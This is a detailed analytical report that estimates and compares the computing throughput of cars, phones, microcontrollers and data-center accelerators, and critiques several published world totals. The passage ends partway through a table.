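A basic driver-assistance system has one camera behind the windshield and one chip. The chip runs neural networks on each video frame to find lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians. Other software uses the results to warn the driver, brake or keep the car in its lane. Mobileye (2026), an Israeli company that had put its chips in more than 230 million vehicles by the end of 2025, calls this level "eyes-on/hands-on" because the driver still does the driving. Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads need more cameras and faster chips. Mobileye's SuperVision, for example, uses 11 cameras. The car does this computing on board because it has to react within a fraction of a second, even without a phone signal.

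Mobileye's *EyeQ* lists 5 INT8 TOPS for the EyeQ6 Lite, which handles a single front camera, and 34 for the EyeQ6 High. The company's SuperVision system uses two EyeQ6 High chips (68 TOPS), and its driverless system uses four (136 TOPS).

NVIDIA's ratings are higher partly because they are sparse figures, which are double the dense rates. The company advertises 275 TOPS for the robotics version of its Orin chip and 254 for the version sold to carmakers, so the dense rates are about 138 and 127. Newsio's *Tesla AI4 vs NVIDIA Thor* (2025) lists Orin's successor, Thor, at 1,000 INT8 TOPS in a table reprinted from the news site Electrek. Thor's dense rate is about 500.

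A chip with a higher TOPS rating does not always respond faster. In Mobileye's *Benchmark Comparison*, the EyeQ6 High took 0.5 milliseconds to classify one image with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. NVIDIA's 275 TOPS Orin took 0.64 milliseconds at full power and 1.64 in a power-saving mode. Mobileye chose the test, and processing one image at a time leaves much of a large chip idle. But speed isn't proportional to TOPS in Mobileye's own chips either, since the EyeQ6 High has only twice the TOPS of the EyeQ5 High but processes ten times as many frames per second.

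### Tesla's fleet

Tesla designs its own computers. Hardware 3 (HW3), which it began installing in 2019, has two chips and a combined rating of 144 TOPS. Hardware 4 (HW4), which Tesla also calls AI4, followed in 2023, and published figures for it differ by a factor of up to five:

- The table reprinted by Newsio gives about 100–150 TOPS for both chips together.
- Basenor's *AI4 vs AI3* (2026), a blog post by a seller of car accessories, gives about 243.
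- Not Tesla App's *Tesla's Next-Gen FSD Computer HW5 AI5 Rumored to Deliver 5x More Power* gives around 500.

The middle figure fits what outsiders have reported about the hardware. Each HW3 chip has two neural-network units, each with 9,216 multiply-add circuits running at 2 GHz. That gives 37 TOPS per unit and 147 for the two-chip computer, close to Tesla's 144. A teardown of HW4 found three such units per chip, running at up to 2.2 GHz. At that speed, each unit delivers 40.6 TOPS and all six deliver 243. Basenor overstates the gain over HW3 by comparing two HW4 chips, at 243 TOPS, with a single HW3 chip, at 72. The gain per car is about 1.7-fold.

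Tesla built its ten-millionth car in the third quarter of 2026, according to *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), a record of the company's December shareholder meeting by the Chinese news agency 财联社. Subtracting scrapped cars and those with older computers leaves about 9.5 million. Tesla builds somewhat fewer than 2 million cars a year, so it must have made about 7 million by the end of 2024. Jarich's estimate in *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?* (2025) that closer to 5 million Teslas were on the road at that time therefore looks too low.

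If 4.5 million cars have HW3 and 5 million have HW4, the fleet's peak is:

$$4.5\text{M} \times 144 + 5\text{M} \times 243 \approx 1{,}860 \text{ million TOPS}$$

That is 1,860 exa-operations per second, or about 940,000 H100e. Assuming 125 TOPS for HW4 would lower the result to 640,000 H100e, and assuming 500 TOPS would raise it to 1.6 million. The result therefore depends much more on the rating assumed for each computer than on the exact number of cars.

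For comparison, a data center with a gigawatt of power can run roughly 450,000 of the GPUs in NVIDIA's GB200 systems, assuming each one needs 2.2 kilowatts including its share of servers, networking and cooling. At 2.53 H100e per GPU, they total 1.15 million H100e, so one very large AI data center can have slightly more nominal 8-bit throughput than all Teslas on the road combined. In April 2024, Tesla had about 35,000 H100s or their equivalent for training and expected 85,000 by the end of that year, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Tesla spent $1bn on AI infrastructure in Q1*. The 2026 fleet has eleven times the nominal throughput of 85,000 H100s.

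Tesla's next computer, AI5, does not affect the 2026 total because Tesla expects volume production only in the second quarter of 2027. Not a Tesla App reports a rumored rating of 2,000–2,500 TOPS. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said one AI5 has five times the useful computing power of two AI4 chips, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip* (2026). Five times the two chips' 243 TOPS is about 1,200 TOPS, well below the rumored rating, but "useful" may account for memory and software as well as peak arithmetic.

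### A few fast computers and many slow ones

Mobileye has the most chips on the road, and most of them are slow. It shipped 29.0 million systems in 2024 and 35.7 million in 2025. For 2026 it expected to ship 10 million in the first quarter and more than 9 million in each later quarter, according to Quartr's *Mobileye Global (MBLY) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). That brings the total shipped to nearly 260 million by the end of September 2026, of which perhaps 230 million are still in use. The EyeQ4, a common model since 2018, reaches about 2.5 TOPS, and older chips are well below 1 TOPS. An average of 3 TOPS per chip is probably an overestimate.

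Horizon Robotics, a Chinese supplier, sells both slow and fast chips. Quartr's *H1 2025 earnings summary* (2025) reports that the company's cumulative shipments passed 10 million in August 2025. Horizon Robotics reported 4.01 million units for 2025, and Quartr's *Horizon Robotics (9660) H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives an expected 5 million for 2026. The total was therefore about 15 million by September 2026.

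About 45% of the 2025 units support navigation-assisted driving, in which the car drives itself along a planned route while the driver supervises. Horizon's shipments of these chips grew almost fivefold that year, which implies about 0.4 million in 2024 and 1.8 million in 2025. If they make up half of 2026 shipments, about 4 million are in use. The latest Journey 6 family ranges from 18 to 560 TOPS, according to Gasgoo's *Horizon Robotics scores 67.6% YoY surge in H1 2025 revenue* (2025). Carmakers have mostly chosen chips in the middle of that range, so the table below uses 100 TOPS for the advanced chips and 6 TOPS for the rest.

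NVIDIA does not publish how many car chips it sells, but its automotive business brought in $1.7 billion in fiscal 2025. If two thirds of that came from Orin chips at $500 each, NVIDIA sold about 2.3 million Orins that year. Both the share and the price are guesses. Three and a half years at that rate would give about 8 million chips. The number of cars is smaller because some models have two or four Orins.

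The figures for Thor, Huawei's computers, and chips designed by the Chinese carmakers NIO and Xpeng are also assumptions. So is the allowance for other suppliers, which covers front-camera chips from companies such as Renesas and Texas Instruments, as well as chips that run dashboard screens.

| Family | In use, millions | Dense 8-bit TOPS each | Total, exa-operations per second | Basis for the count |
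|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla HW3 | 4.5 | 144 | 650 | Production |
| Tesla HW4 | 5 | 243 | 1,220 | Production |
| NVIDIA Orin | 8 | 127 | 1,020 | Revenue and assumed price |
| NVIDIA Thor | 0.5 | 500 | 250 | Assumed |
| Huawei, NIO, Xpeng | 3 | 250 | 750 | Assumed |
| Horizon, advanced | 4 | 100 | 400 | Shipments |
| Horizon, basic | 11 | 6 | 70 | Shipments |
| Mobileye | 230 | 3 | 690 | Shipments |
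| Other camera and dashboard chips | 250 | 4 | 1,000 | Assumed |
| **Total** | 516 | 12 | 6,050 | |

The 25 million fast computers and chips are 5% of the units but provide 71% of the throughput. If all 516 million units ran at an Orin's 127 TOPS, they would total 33 million H100e, eleven times the total in the table.

Half of the total comes from the three rows based on assumptions and the Orin estimate. Halving those four figures would lower the total to 2.3 million H100e, and doubling them would raise it to 4.6 million. Even the higher total is about half the computing power that data-center chip makers probably sold in the third quarter of 2026. Few vehicle-chip suppliers publish FP16 or FP32 ratings, so there is no comparable total for vehicles in those formats.

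### Musk's proposal to use parked cars

Musk has twice suggested on earnings calls that Tesla's cars could run AI models for other people while parked. He first raised the idea in April 2024, comparing it to Amazon's cloud business. On the October 22, 2025, call, while discussing the AI5 chip, he imagined a fleet of perhaps 100 million cars with a kilowatt of inference capability each, or 100 gigawatts in total, according to The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The cars would already have the power supply and cooling that data-center operators have to build.

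Both inputs are far above today's figures. The current fleet is less than a tenth of the assumed 100 million cars. On the same call, Musk said he hoped to reach a production rate of 3 million cars a year within 24 months. At that rate, building the other 90 million would take 30 years, and owners would have scrapped most of the early cars by then.

The power assumption is also high. Tesla said in 2019 that HW3 uses about 72 watts, and HW4 probably uses 100 to 300 watts. At those levels, the current fleet would draw 0.8 to 1.8 gigawatts, or one to two percent of what Musk described.

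Power is an awkward unit for this comparison because it does not measure how many operations a car can perform. If each of the 100 million cars in the imagined fleet had an AI5 at 2,000 TOPS, the fleet would equal about 100 million H100s, more than twice the accelerators sold by September 2026. But if data-center capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach that level in about eleven months.

The idea moved closer to a product in March 2026, when Musk announced "Digital Optimus", software that operates a computer by watching the screen and using the keyboard and mouse. He said it works on all cars with AI4, "so your car can do office work for you when not driving", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says 'Digital Optimus' Works On All Tesla Cars*. The 5 million HW4 cars have a combined nominal peak of about 610,000 H100e. Tesla also plans to put dedicated units at its charging stations,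 where Musk said about seven gigawatts of power is available.

Memory limits what a parked car could do. Each HW4 chip has 16 GB, and a planned upgrade would double that, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026). On the October 2025 call, Musk said that Grok, the large language model from his company xAI, could not possibly fit in a car and that Tesla's own models were perhaps 5–10% of its size. A car would therefore have to run small models or send the harder parts of a task to a data center. It would also need to be plugged in for long jobs, since drawing one kilowatt for ten hours uses 10 kWh, a substantial part of a typical electric car's battery.

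### Cameras, televisions, robots and microcontrollers

The remaining devices range from security cameras to thermostats. Reuther and colleagues put chips for cameras, small drones and robots in an "embedded" class, below chips for driving. They put chips that detect a spoken wake word or read small sensors in a "very low power" class. Their survey covers the speed of these chips but not how many are in use.

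Cameras and televisions probably add little. If 300 million cameras have an AI chip with 2 TOPS and a billion smart televisions average 0.5 TOPS, they total roughly 1,100 exa-operations per second, or about 560,000 H100e. Factories have fewer than 5 million industrial robots. If every robot had an Orin, which is far more computing power than most have, they would add at most 350,000 H100e.

Humanoid robots could become a larger source of computing power. Tesla eventually aims to build a million Optimus robots a year at its Fremont factory. If each had a 2,000 TOPS AI5 chip, a year's output would have about as much computing power as a million H100s. Musk does not expect large-scale production before the fourth quarter of 2027.

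Microcontrollers are the small, cheap processors that run appliances, toys, sensors and car parts. Tens of billions are in use, more than all the other devices combined. A simple one might run at 100 MHz and finish two multiply-adds, or four operations, per clock tick. That gives 0.4 billion operations per second, or 0.0004 TOPS. For 30 billion chips:

$$30 \times 10^{9} \times 0.4 \times 10^{9} = 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

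That is 12 exa-operations per second, equal to about 6,000 H100s. One iPhone NPU, at 35 TOPS, has the nominal throughput of nearly 90,000 of these microcontrollers.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumed average:

| Average per chip, TOPS | What it would mean | 30 billion chips, exa-operations per second | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | All are simple microcontrollers | 12 | 6,000 |
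| 0.005 | One in a hundred has a 0.5 TOPS NPU | about 160 | 80,000 |
| 0.1 | One in five has a 0.5 TOPS NPU | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 | All match a cheap phone | 30,000 | 15 million |

Most microcontrollers have no NPU, so the first two rows are the realistic ones. An error of ten billion chips would change either row's total by only a third, but the last row's total is 2,500 times the first's. The assumed performance per chip also matters most in any other estimate that starts from a very large chip count, including one on an internet forum that begins with 27 billion Arm chips.

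## Published estimates of the world total

Six publications from about 2022 to 2026 estimate the world's computing power or make a claim about how much of it is outside data centers. Three give a number: a calculation from GPU spending, an answer on an internet forum and an economist's blog post. The spending calculation is the most reliable, although it is for early 2023 and probably underestimates everything except PC graphics chips. The blog post's total is about twenty times too low. The other three, a research paper and two reports by consultants, contain no total for consumer devices.

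### From GPU spending to FLOP/s

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) starts from money instead of device counts. For each year, the research group multiplied three quantities, then added up the years:

$$C = \sum_y M_y \times p_y \times s_y$$

Here $M_y$ is the world's spending on GPUs in year $y$, $p_y$ is the FP32 throughput that a dollar bought that year, and $s_y$ is the share of that year's GPUs that still work. For example, spending 30 billion dollars at 30 billion FLOP/s per dollar would buy 900 exaFLOP/s. If 90% of those GPUs still worked, they would contribute 810 exaFLOP/s to the total.

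| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Exponential growth before 2017, none from 2022 to 2023 | Slow linear growth before 2017, fast growth after | Flat from 2010 to 2017, exponential growth to 2023 |
| FLOP/s per dollar | Trend for machine-learning GPUs | Trend for all GPUs | Trend for the GPUs with the best value |
| Average lifetime | 3 years | 6 years | All GPUs since 2010 still work |
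| **Result, exaFLOP/s in FP32** | 1,400 | 3,950 | 7,710 |

The spending figures come from consulting firms' market reports, most of them paywalled. The throughput per dollar comes from a 2022 study of GPU prices. The lifetime estimates have the least evidence. The central case relies on anecdotes that GPUs last five years under heavy use and seven or more under moderate use. With an average lifetime of six years and a standard deviation of 1.5, about 98% of GPUs still work after three years, half after six and 2% after nine.

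AI Impacts then added Google's TPUs. Google had reported that its Oklahoma data center had 9 exaFLOP/s of TPU capacity, and seven of its data centers seemed to have TPUs. AI Impacts assumed that each site had the same number of chips but that some had older, slower models, which gives 29.3 exaFLOP/s in BF16. The low estimate counts only Oklahoma, and the high estimate multiplies its 9 exaFLOP/s by seven. Adding TPUs raises the central total from 3.95 × 10²¹ to 3.98 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

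Adding BF16 to FP32 is a mistake, although it barely affects the sum. The justification, that BF16 covers the same range of values as FP32, has little to do with how fast a chip runs each format. An A100 reaches 19.5 teraFLOP/s in FP32 on ordinary cores and 312 in BF16 on matrix units. By Epoch AI's estimates, the A100s and H100s that NVIDIA sold in its fiscal 2023 total 19 exaFLOP/s in FP32, less than the 29 for TPUs, but about 290 in BF16, ten times the TPU figure. The mixed sum therefore wrongly makes Google's TPUs appear to have more computing power than these NVIDIA chips.

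The calculation also combines gaming cards, data-center GPUs and integrated graphics, although a dollar buys very different amounts of FP32 throughput in these markets. An A100 at about $12,200 provided 1.6 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The average desktop card cost $360 in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *2020 GPU Sales Failed to Impress, Despite Record Demand* (2021). If that card reached 5 teraFLOP/s, it provided 14 billion FLOP/s per dollar, nearly nine times as much as the A100. The 19 exaFLOP/s of A100s and H100s is about 0.5% of the 3,950 exaFLOP/s total. Older data-center cards would raise that share, but almost all of the total must be consumer hardware.

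Integrated graphics cause a different problem. A sample from one of the market reports includes revenue for the GPUs in Apple's devices. Apple does not sell these GPUs separately, so their throughput per dollar depends on how the consulting firm divided up the price of a phone or laptop.

Prices can also move independently of throughput. Dow's *Add-in board market reaches $51.8 billion in 2021* reports shipments of 42 million desktop cards in 2020 and over 50 million in 2021. Spending on them more than tripled, from $14.8 billion to $51.8 billion, as shortages and cryptocurrency mining pushed the average price to about $1,000. Applying a steady trend in FLOP/s per dollar to this spending would imply three and a half times as much new throughput in 2021 as in 2020, though makers shipped only about a fifth more cards. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to several firms' spending figures, which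 should reduce this error.

A device count gives a similar total. Makers shipped roughly 400 million discrete GPUs for desktops and laptops in the six years to March 2023. If the 170 million sold since October 2020 averaged 12 teraFLOP/s and the 230 million older ones averaged 5, together they had about 3,200 exaFLOP/s, or 2,700 after a 15% reduction for slow cards that the Steam survey misses. Integrated GPUs in 1.2 billion office PCs would add 900 exaFLOP/s at 0.75 teraFLOP/s each. The total is then 3,600–4,100 exaFLOP/s, a range that includes AI Impacts' estimate of 3,950.

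Some of that agreement is luck, since the top of AI Impacts' own range is more than five times the bottom. Including phones and consoles would also raise the device count considerably, and because the market reports are paywalled, it is hard to tell how much of the value of phones and consoles the spending figures include. The estimate is best read as an FP32 total for PC graphics chips in early 2023.

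As a check, AI Impacts compared its total with the computing power Google used to train its language model PaLM. Training took 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations over 64 days, which averages 0.46 exaFLOP/s, or about 0.01% of the total. AI Impacts called this plausible, but a total ten times larger or smaller would have looked plausible too. In December 2024 it added a note that the analysis had not distinguished typical from maximum performance and that the figures probably describe the maximum. They can therefore be compared with other peak totals.

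### Graphics cards and Arm chips

The forum answer, probably from 2022, counts devices. It takes 12 million graphics cards a year, five years of sales and 20 teraFLOP/s per card:

$$12 \times 10^{6} \times 5 \times 20 \times 10^{12} = 1.2 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

The count includes data-center cards but not laptop GPUs. The speed is what an RTX 2080, an upper-range gaming card from 2018, reaches in FP16 on its ordinary cores.

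The forum answer's figure of 12 million is about one quarter's sales. Dow (2021), in *Graphics add-in board market reached $13.7 billion for Q3’21*, reported shipments of 12.7 million cards for the third quarter of 2021. *GPU shipments increased by 25% in 2021, raising questions about shortage* (Digital Trends, 2021) then gave the same 12.7 million as the number for the whole year. The forum answer may have taken the error from that article. If so, the answer dates from 2022, because it attributes the 12 million to "last year".

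Makers shipped more than 50 million desktop cards in 2021, about 41.5 million in 2020 and 38.5 million in 2019. According to Tom's Hardware, annual sales before 2019 were higher than in 2020, so the five-year total was at least 213 million, compared with the 60 million in the forum answer. At 20 teraFLOP/s each, 213 million cards would provide about 4,300 exaFLOP/s.

But an RTX 2080 was much faster than a typical card. Assigning 12 teraFLOP/s to each of the 61 million cards sold from October 2020 and 5 teraFLOP/s to each of the other 152 million gives about 1,500 exaFLOP/s in FP32. The answer's estimate of 1,200 exaFLOP/s is fairly close because it counts too few cards but overestimates their speed, and these errors partly cancel. It still leaves out laptops and matrix units, so it is a poor measure of the cards' speed in AI work.

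The second half of the answer concerns chips with processor cores designed by Arm, whose designs are in nearly all phones and a large share of microcontrollers. The author multiplies 27 billion chips a year by five years and 10 billion FLOP/s per chip to get 1.35 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and suggests from this that low-power embedded devices have more computing power than GPUs.

The answer's conclusion is wrong, although its count of 27 billion chips a year is close to the 25 billion Arm reported for 2020. Arm (2021) reported that 4.4 billion of the 6.7 billion chips its partners shipped in one quarter had Cortex-M cores, the family for microcontrollers. If two thirds of the 27 billion chips are simple microcontrollers that each perform 0.4 billion operations per second, five years of them add up to only 36 exa-operations per second, or 3% of the 1,350.

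Phones can supply the rest. Makers shipped about 1.3 billion smartphones a year at the time, and at only 0.2 teraFLOP/s each, they would account for nearly all of the answer's yearly figure of 270 exaFLOP/s. Most phones' GPUs were probably faster than that, so 10 billion FLOP/s is a reasonable and perhaps low average for an Arm chip. But about 5% of the chips provide most of the computing power, and those chips are in phones rather than sensors and appliances.

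### A guess of ten billion TOPS

In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* (May 2026), DeLong guessed that the world has perhaps 10¹⁰ TOPS of computing power, with 4 × 10⁸ of that in supercomputers, heavily used cloud systems and well-run company data centers. He concluded that most of the world's computing power is in people's pockets and on their desks.

DeLong, an economist, guessed that the world total would be 10¹⁰ TOPS in 2026. He was writing about his own desktop computer, a Mac Studio that he rated at about 100 TOPS in 8-bit operations. He started from a figure of 10⁵ TOPS for 2006, from research on the world's information capacity. Reaching 10¹⁰ by 2026 requires growth of 78% a year. He then checked the guess by dividing it among roughly 10¹⁰ people, which gives one TOPS per person, or a hundredth of his Mac's capacity. He thought that was about right.

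DeLong's data-center figure of 4 × 10⁸ TOPS, for heavily used systems, is far too low. It equals about 200,000 H100s, less than a fifth of what a single one-gigawatt data center can hold. The accelerators sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. At 1,979 TOPS per H100, their combined peak was about 4 × 10¹⁰ TOPS, which is 100 times DeLong's data-center figure and four times his total for the whole world. Excluding chips that were still waiting for installation lowers the peak to about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ TOPS, which is still 80 times his data-center figure.

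The number format may explain part of the error. DeLong mentions Epoch AI's growth rate for AI chips but not its total. For a total, he cites The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, a 2023 newsletter post that deliberately leaves out consumer devices. It estimates at most 25 exaFLOP/s for public clouds, with 15 from a guessed 30 million servers and up to 10 from GPUs. The 500 fastest listed supercomputers add 5.2 exaFLOP/s.

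Those figures are for FP64, a 64-bit format for scientific computing that AI rarely uses. The slower plug-in version of the H100 reaches 26 teraFLOP/s in FP64 but 1,513 trillion operations per second (TOPS) in dense 8-bit arithmetic, 58 times as many. A forecast in The Chip Letter put NVIDIA's 2023 H100 shipments at 550,000, which would provide 14 exaFLOP/s in FP64 or 8.3 × 10⁸ TOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit figure is twice the throughput that DeLong estimated for all the world's heavily used systems in 2026.

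DeLong's consumer figure is also too low. Alone, phones capable of generative AI have about 3.7 × 10¹⁰ TOPS, nearly four times his world total. The central estimates for NPUs, gaming cards and vehicles in September 2026 add up to about 1.2 × 10¹¹ TOPS. Adding the accelerators sold by then brings the world total to about 2 × 10¹¹ TOPS, twenty times DeLong's guess.

The device totals support his conclusion, but much less strongly. His numbers put 96% of computing power outside heavily used systems, while the device totals put about 58% of 8-bit throughput outside data centers in September 2026. If the low cases for phones, gaming cards and vehicles are right, that share falls to slightly under half.

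DeLong's 96% roughly matches the distribution in 2007. MIRI's *The world's distribution of computation (initial findings)* reports that 66% of general-purpose computing capacity that year was in PCs, 25% in game consoles, 6% in phones and handheld organizers, and 3% in servers and mainframes. On a second measure, "effective" capacity, servers and supercomputers had 15%. This fits DeLong's broader point that heavily used machines do a disproportionate share of the work.

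He also made an error when comparing his Mac with the machines doing that work. He correctly calculated that 100 TOPS is 0.00002% of 5 × 10⁸ TOPS, but then wrote that 500 people like him could do 1% of the world's computing. On his own figures, it would take 50,000. With 4 × 10¹⁰ TOPS in data centers, matching 1% of that would take 4 million people, each running a Mac Studio constantly at its peak.

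### "Comparable to the cloud"

*On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (December 2025) describes CLEAVE, a system that splits the matrix multiplications of AI training among phones and laptops. The paper's background section calls the combined computing power of such devices "comparable to the cloud" because there are billions of them and they are idle for eight hours a day on average. It gives no total to support the comparison.

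The source cited for their scale is an article about the energy that phones and data centers use for machine learning. It counts about 6.6 billion smartphones but does not add up their throughput or compare it with the cloud's. Its main finding about training is that phones are less energy-efficient than data centers. In one example, they used about twelve times as much energy.

The paper gives 5–7 teraFLOP/s for a phone. At the lower figure, 6.6 billion phones alone would total 33,000 exaFLOP/s, compared with 20,000 in dense FP16 for all the accelerators sold by the end of 2025.

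Both inputs are too high. Only the fastest phones reach 5–7 teraFLOP/s. The 4.7 billion smartphones in use average about 1.6 teraFLOP/s each, or about 7,500 exaFLOP/s in total, which is less than 40% of the accelerators' total at the end of 2025. The paper also gives 27 teraFLOP/s for a laptop with Apple's M3 Pro chip. For these speeds, it cites a 2018 article on testing Android phones, published five years before the M3 Pro was released.

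The claim is closer to true in 8-bit arithmetic, where the NPUs in phones, tablets and laptops nominally come close to the accelerators' 83,000 exa-operations per second. But if each device is available for only eight hours a day, the NPUs' average falls to about 22,000, roughly a quarter of the accelerators' total. FP16 is also the more relevant format, because the paper is about training and device makers design NPUs mainly to run finished models.

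CLEAVE's performance results cannot be used to estimate the world total, because the largest test covers 8,192 devices. Even if all of them were laptops at 27 teraFLOP/s, their combined nominal FP16 throughput would equal that of about 220 H100s. The paper describes its training times as comparable to the cloud's, but that comparison is with a group of GPUs of around that size or smaller.

A few months earlier, Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025) made a more cautious claim in *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge*. They counted over 6.5 billion smartphones and argued that, with the right incentives, a subset of them could provide as much computing power as the cloud offers for training a model. This claim is much easier to defend, since a training run uses only a small part of the world's accelerators.

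But they also underrate data-center chips. They list the H100 at 267 teraFLOP/s in FP16 and Apple's M2 Ultra at 53, a fivefold difference. The 267 figure is four times the H100's FP32 rate, so it probably describes the chip's ordinary cores. Its matrix units reach 989 teraFLOP/s, which makes the difference almost nineteenfold.

Xue and colleagues also measured training speed, which few sources on this subject do. They timed 100 training steps of a language model with 125 million parameters on three machines. An NVIDIA A5000, a workstation GPU used to represent a cloud GPU, took 250 seconds. An Apple laptop took 480 seconds. A phone with a Snapdragon 888, a flagship chip from 2021, took 3,510 seconds, about 14 times as long as the GPU. The difference would probably be larger with a bigger model, because one this small may not use a large GPU's full capacity.

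### Two forecasts without a device total

*GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, September 2024) estimates that the world's computing supply has grown by about 60% a year since the 1970s. The report was published by the BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's research arm. To calculate this rate, the team multiplied the number of devices of each type by their average speed, using mainframes and minicomputers for 1971 and PCs, mobile devices and servers for 2023. They must have had a 2023 total for each device type, but they published only the growth rate.

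The total can't be calculated from that growth rate, because a difference of five percentage points changes the result about fivefold. Growth of 60% a year over 52 years multiplies the starting figure by about 4 × 10¹⁰, while 55% gives 8 × 10⁹ and 65% gives 2 × 10¹¹. The calculation also mixes floating-point operations with instructions per second, which are different units.

The only totals in the report are for AI chips in data centers. Azhar and colleagues estimate that these chips, running at 50% of their peak speed, could perform about 7 × 10²⁸ operations in 2023. Dividing by 0.5 and by the 31.5 million seconds in a year gives a peak of about 4,400 exa-operations per second, or 2.2 million H100e. The total from Epoch AI's figures is 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023.

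The two totals agree more closely than the inputs behind them. The BCG calculation treats 650,000 of NVIDIA's chips from 2022 and 2023 as H100s and the other 5.8 million as A100s. Epoch AI counts only about a million A100s and A800s sold since 2022, because most of NVIDIA's other data-center cards were smaller models. Azhar and colleagues forecast a supply of 4 × 10³⁰ operations for 2028, which implies a peak of about 130 million H100e. They call this forecast moderate. If the accelerator stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will pass that level around the end of 2027.

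*AI beyond data centers* (2025), by the policy consultancy Access Partnership, argues that phones, PCs and other devices should take over some AI work from data centers. It forecasts that in 2030, inference demand will be 32.8 "QFLOPs" and data centers will be able to supply 14.1, leaving a gap of 18.7. It gives no total for the devices' computing power, so its figures cannot show whether the devices could fill the gap.

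One QFLOP is 10³⁰ operations. The explanation of the unit also defines FLOP as operations per second, but as a rate, 14.1 QFLOPs would require about seven quadrillion H100s. The chart shows annual supply and demand, so its figures must be operations per year. Averaged over a year, 14.1 QFLOPs is 447,000 exa-operations per second, or about 226 million H100s running constantly at their 8-bit peak.

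The gap is equivalent to 300 million H100s by the same conversion. That is nearly nine times the combined nominal peak of all the NPUs in phones, tablets and laptops in 2026, even if those devices ran at full speed day and night.

The demand forecast does not follow from its stated assumptions either. Access Partnership expects generative AI to need 25 QFLOPs in 2030 and to make up 40% of AI demand, which implies a total of 62.5 QFLOPs. Subtracting the 10–25% for training leaves 47–56 QFLOPs for inference, well above the published 32.8. The 40% may be a misprint for 60%, which would give 31–38 QFLOPs for inference.

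Access Partnership recommends grants and tax credits for companies that develop on-device chips and models, so it would be useful to know who paid for the work. It does not name a funder in the opening pages or the description of its methodology.

### The estimates in common units

The table gives each figure in exa-operations per second and as the number of H100s with the same peak in the same format. The H100 counts are comparable only between rows with the same format and type of circuit. The table omits totals for phones alone, such as Counterpoint's.

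| Estimate | Coverage | Format | Exa-operations per second | H100s, millions | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum answer, about 2022 | Desktop and data-center graphics cards | FP16, ordinary cores | 1,200 | 10 | Two large errors roughly cancel |
| Forum answer, about 2022 | Arm chips | Not stated; FP32 assumed | 1,350 | 20 | Plausible, but mostly phones |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | GPUs of all kinds | FP32 | 3,950 (1,400–7,710) | 59 (21–115) | Close to a count of PC GPUs |
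| AI Impacts, 2023 | Google's TPUs | BF16, matrix units | 29 (9–63) | 0.03 (0.01–0.06) | Rests on one data center |
| Azhar and colleagues, 2024 | Data-center AI chips in 2023 | 8-bit | 4,400 | 2.2 | About 40% above Epoch AI's count |
| Access Partnership, 2025 | Data-center inference in 2030 | Not stated; 8-bit assumed | 447,000 | 226 | A forecast of yearly output, not peak |
| *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge*, 2025 | Phones; calculated from the paper's inputs | FP16 | 33,000 | 33 | About four times too high |
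| DeLong, 2026 | All computing | 8-bit | 10,000 | 5 | About twenty times too low |
| DeLong, 2026 | Heavily used systems | 8-bit | 400 | 0.2 | About a hundred times too low |

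## How the data-center share has changed since 2022

Data-center accelerators' share of total 8-bit throughput, counting accelerators, consumer devices and edge devices, rose from about 4% in March 2023 to about 42% in September 2026. Their share of dense FP16 throughput on GPUs and accelerators rose from 5% to 54% over the same period. In FP32 their share rose from under 1% to 10%, so consumer hardware still has most of the throughput in that format. These shares are calculated from peak ratings, and the 2023 figures are the roughest.

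### Totals at four dates

The consumer totals for September 2026 are the central estimates for gaming hardware, phones and computers, and vehicles. Earlier totals have to be worked out by moving the same method back in time. For graphics cards, that means adding up the six years of shipments before each date. In the six years to March 2025, makers sold about 98 million discrete GPUs before October 2020, 138 million in the next two years and 149 million after that. In FP32, they total:

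$$(98 \times 5 + 138 \times 12 + 149 \times 17) \times 0.85 \approx 4{,}000\ \text{exaFLOP/s}$$

Cards in the newest group average 17 teraFLOP/s here, compared with 20 in the 2026 estimate, because RTX 50 cards had only just gone on sale. The usual factor of 0.85 allows for slower cards that are missing from the Steam survey. Consoles add about 1,100 exaFLOP/s.

The main change in phones is how many can run generative AI. About 350 million such phones were in use in March 2025, and at 35 TOPS each they could perform about 12,000 exa-operations per second. Another 2.1 billion older flagships and mid-range phones, at an assumed 7 TOPS each, added about 15,000. Tablets, computers and cheap phones bring the total for NPUs to 34,000. In March 2023, practically no phones could run generative AI, and the 2 billion better phones had an assumed 5 TOPS each.

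The table's accelerator total for March 2023 also relies on an assumption that chips sold before 2022, mainly A100s from 2020 and 2021, add 0.2 million H100e. The other 0.4 million H100e is the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly data on sales from the start of 2022 to March 2023. The assumed amount is a third of the 2023 total but only 0.5% of the 2026 total.

All figures in the next table are in exa-operations per second.

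| Format and hardware | March 2023 | March 2025 | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FP32** | | | | |
| Accelerators | 40 | 570 | 950 | 1,550 |
| Gaming cards and consoles | 3,500 | 5,100 | 6,150 | 6,950 |
| GPUs in phones, tablets and PCs | 3,000 | 4,700 | 5,700 | 7,000 |
| **Dense FP16** | | | | |
| Accelerators | 600 | 9,200 | 20,000 | 42,000 |
| Gaming cards and consoles | 6,800 | 14,000 | 18,200 | 22,200 |
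| GPUs in phones, tablets and PCs | 5,200 | 8,500 | 10,500 | 13,000 |
| **Dense 8-bit** | | | | |
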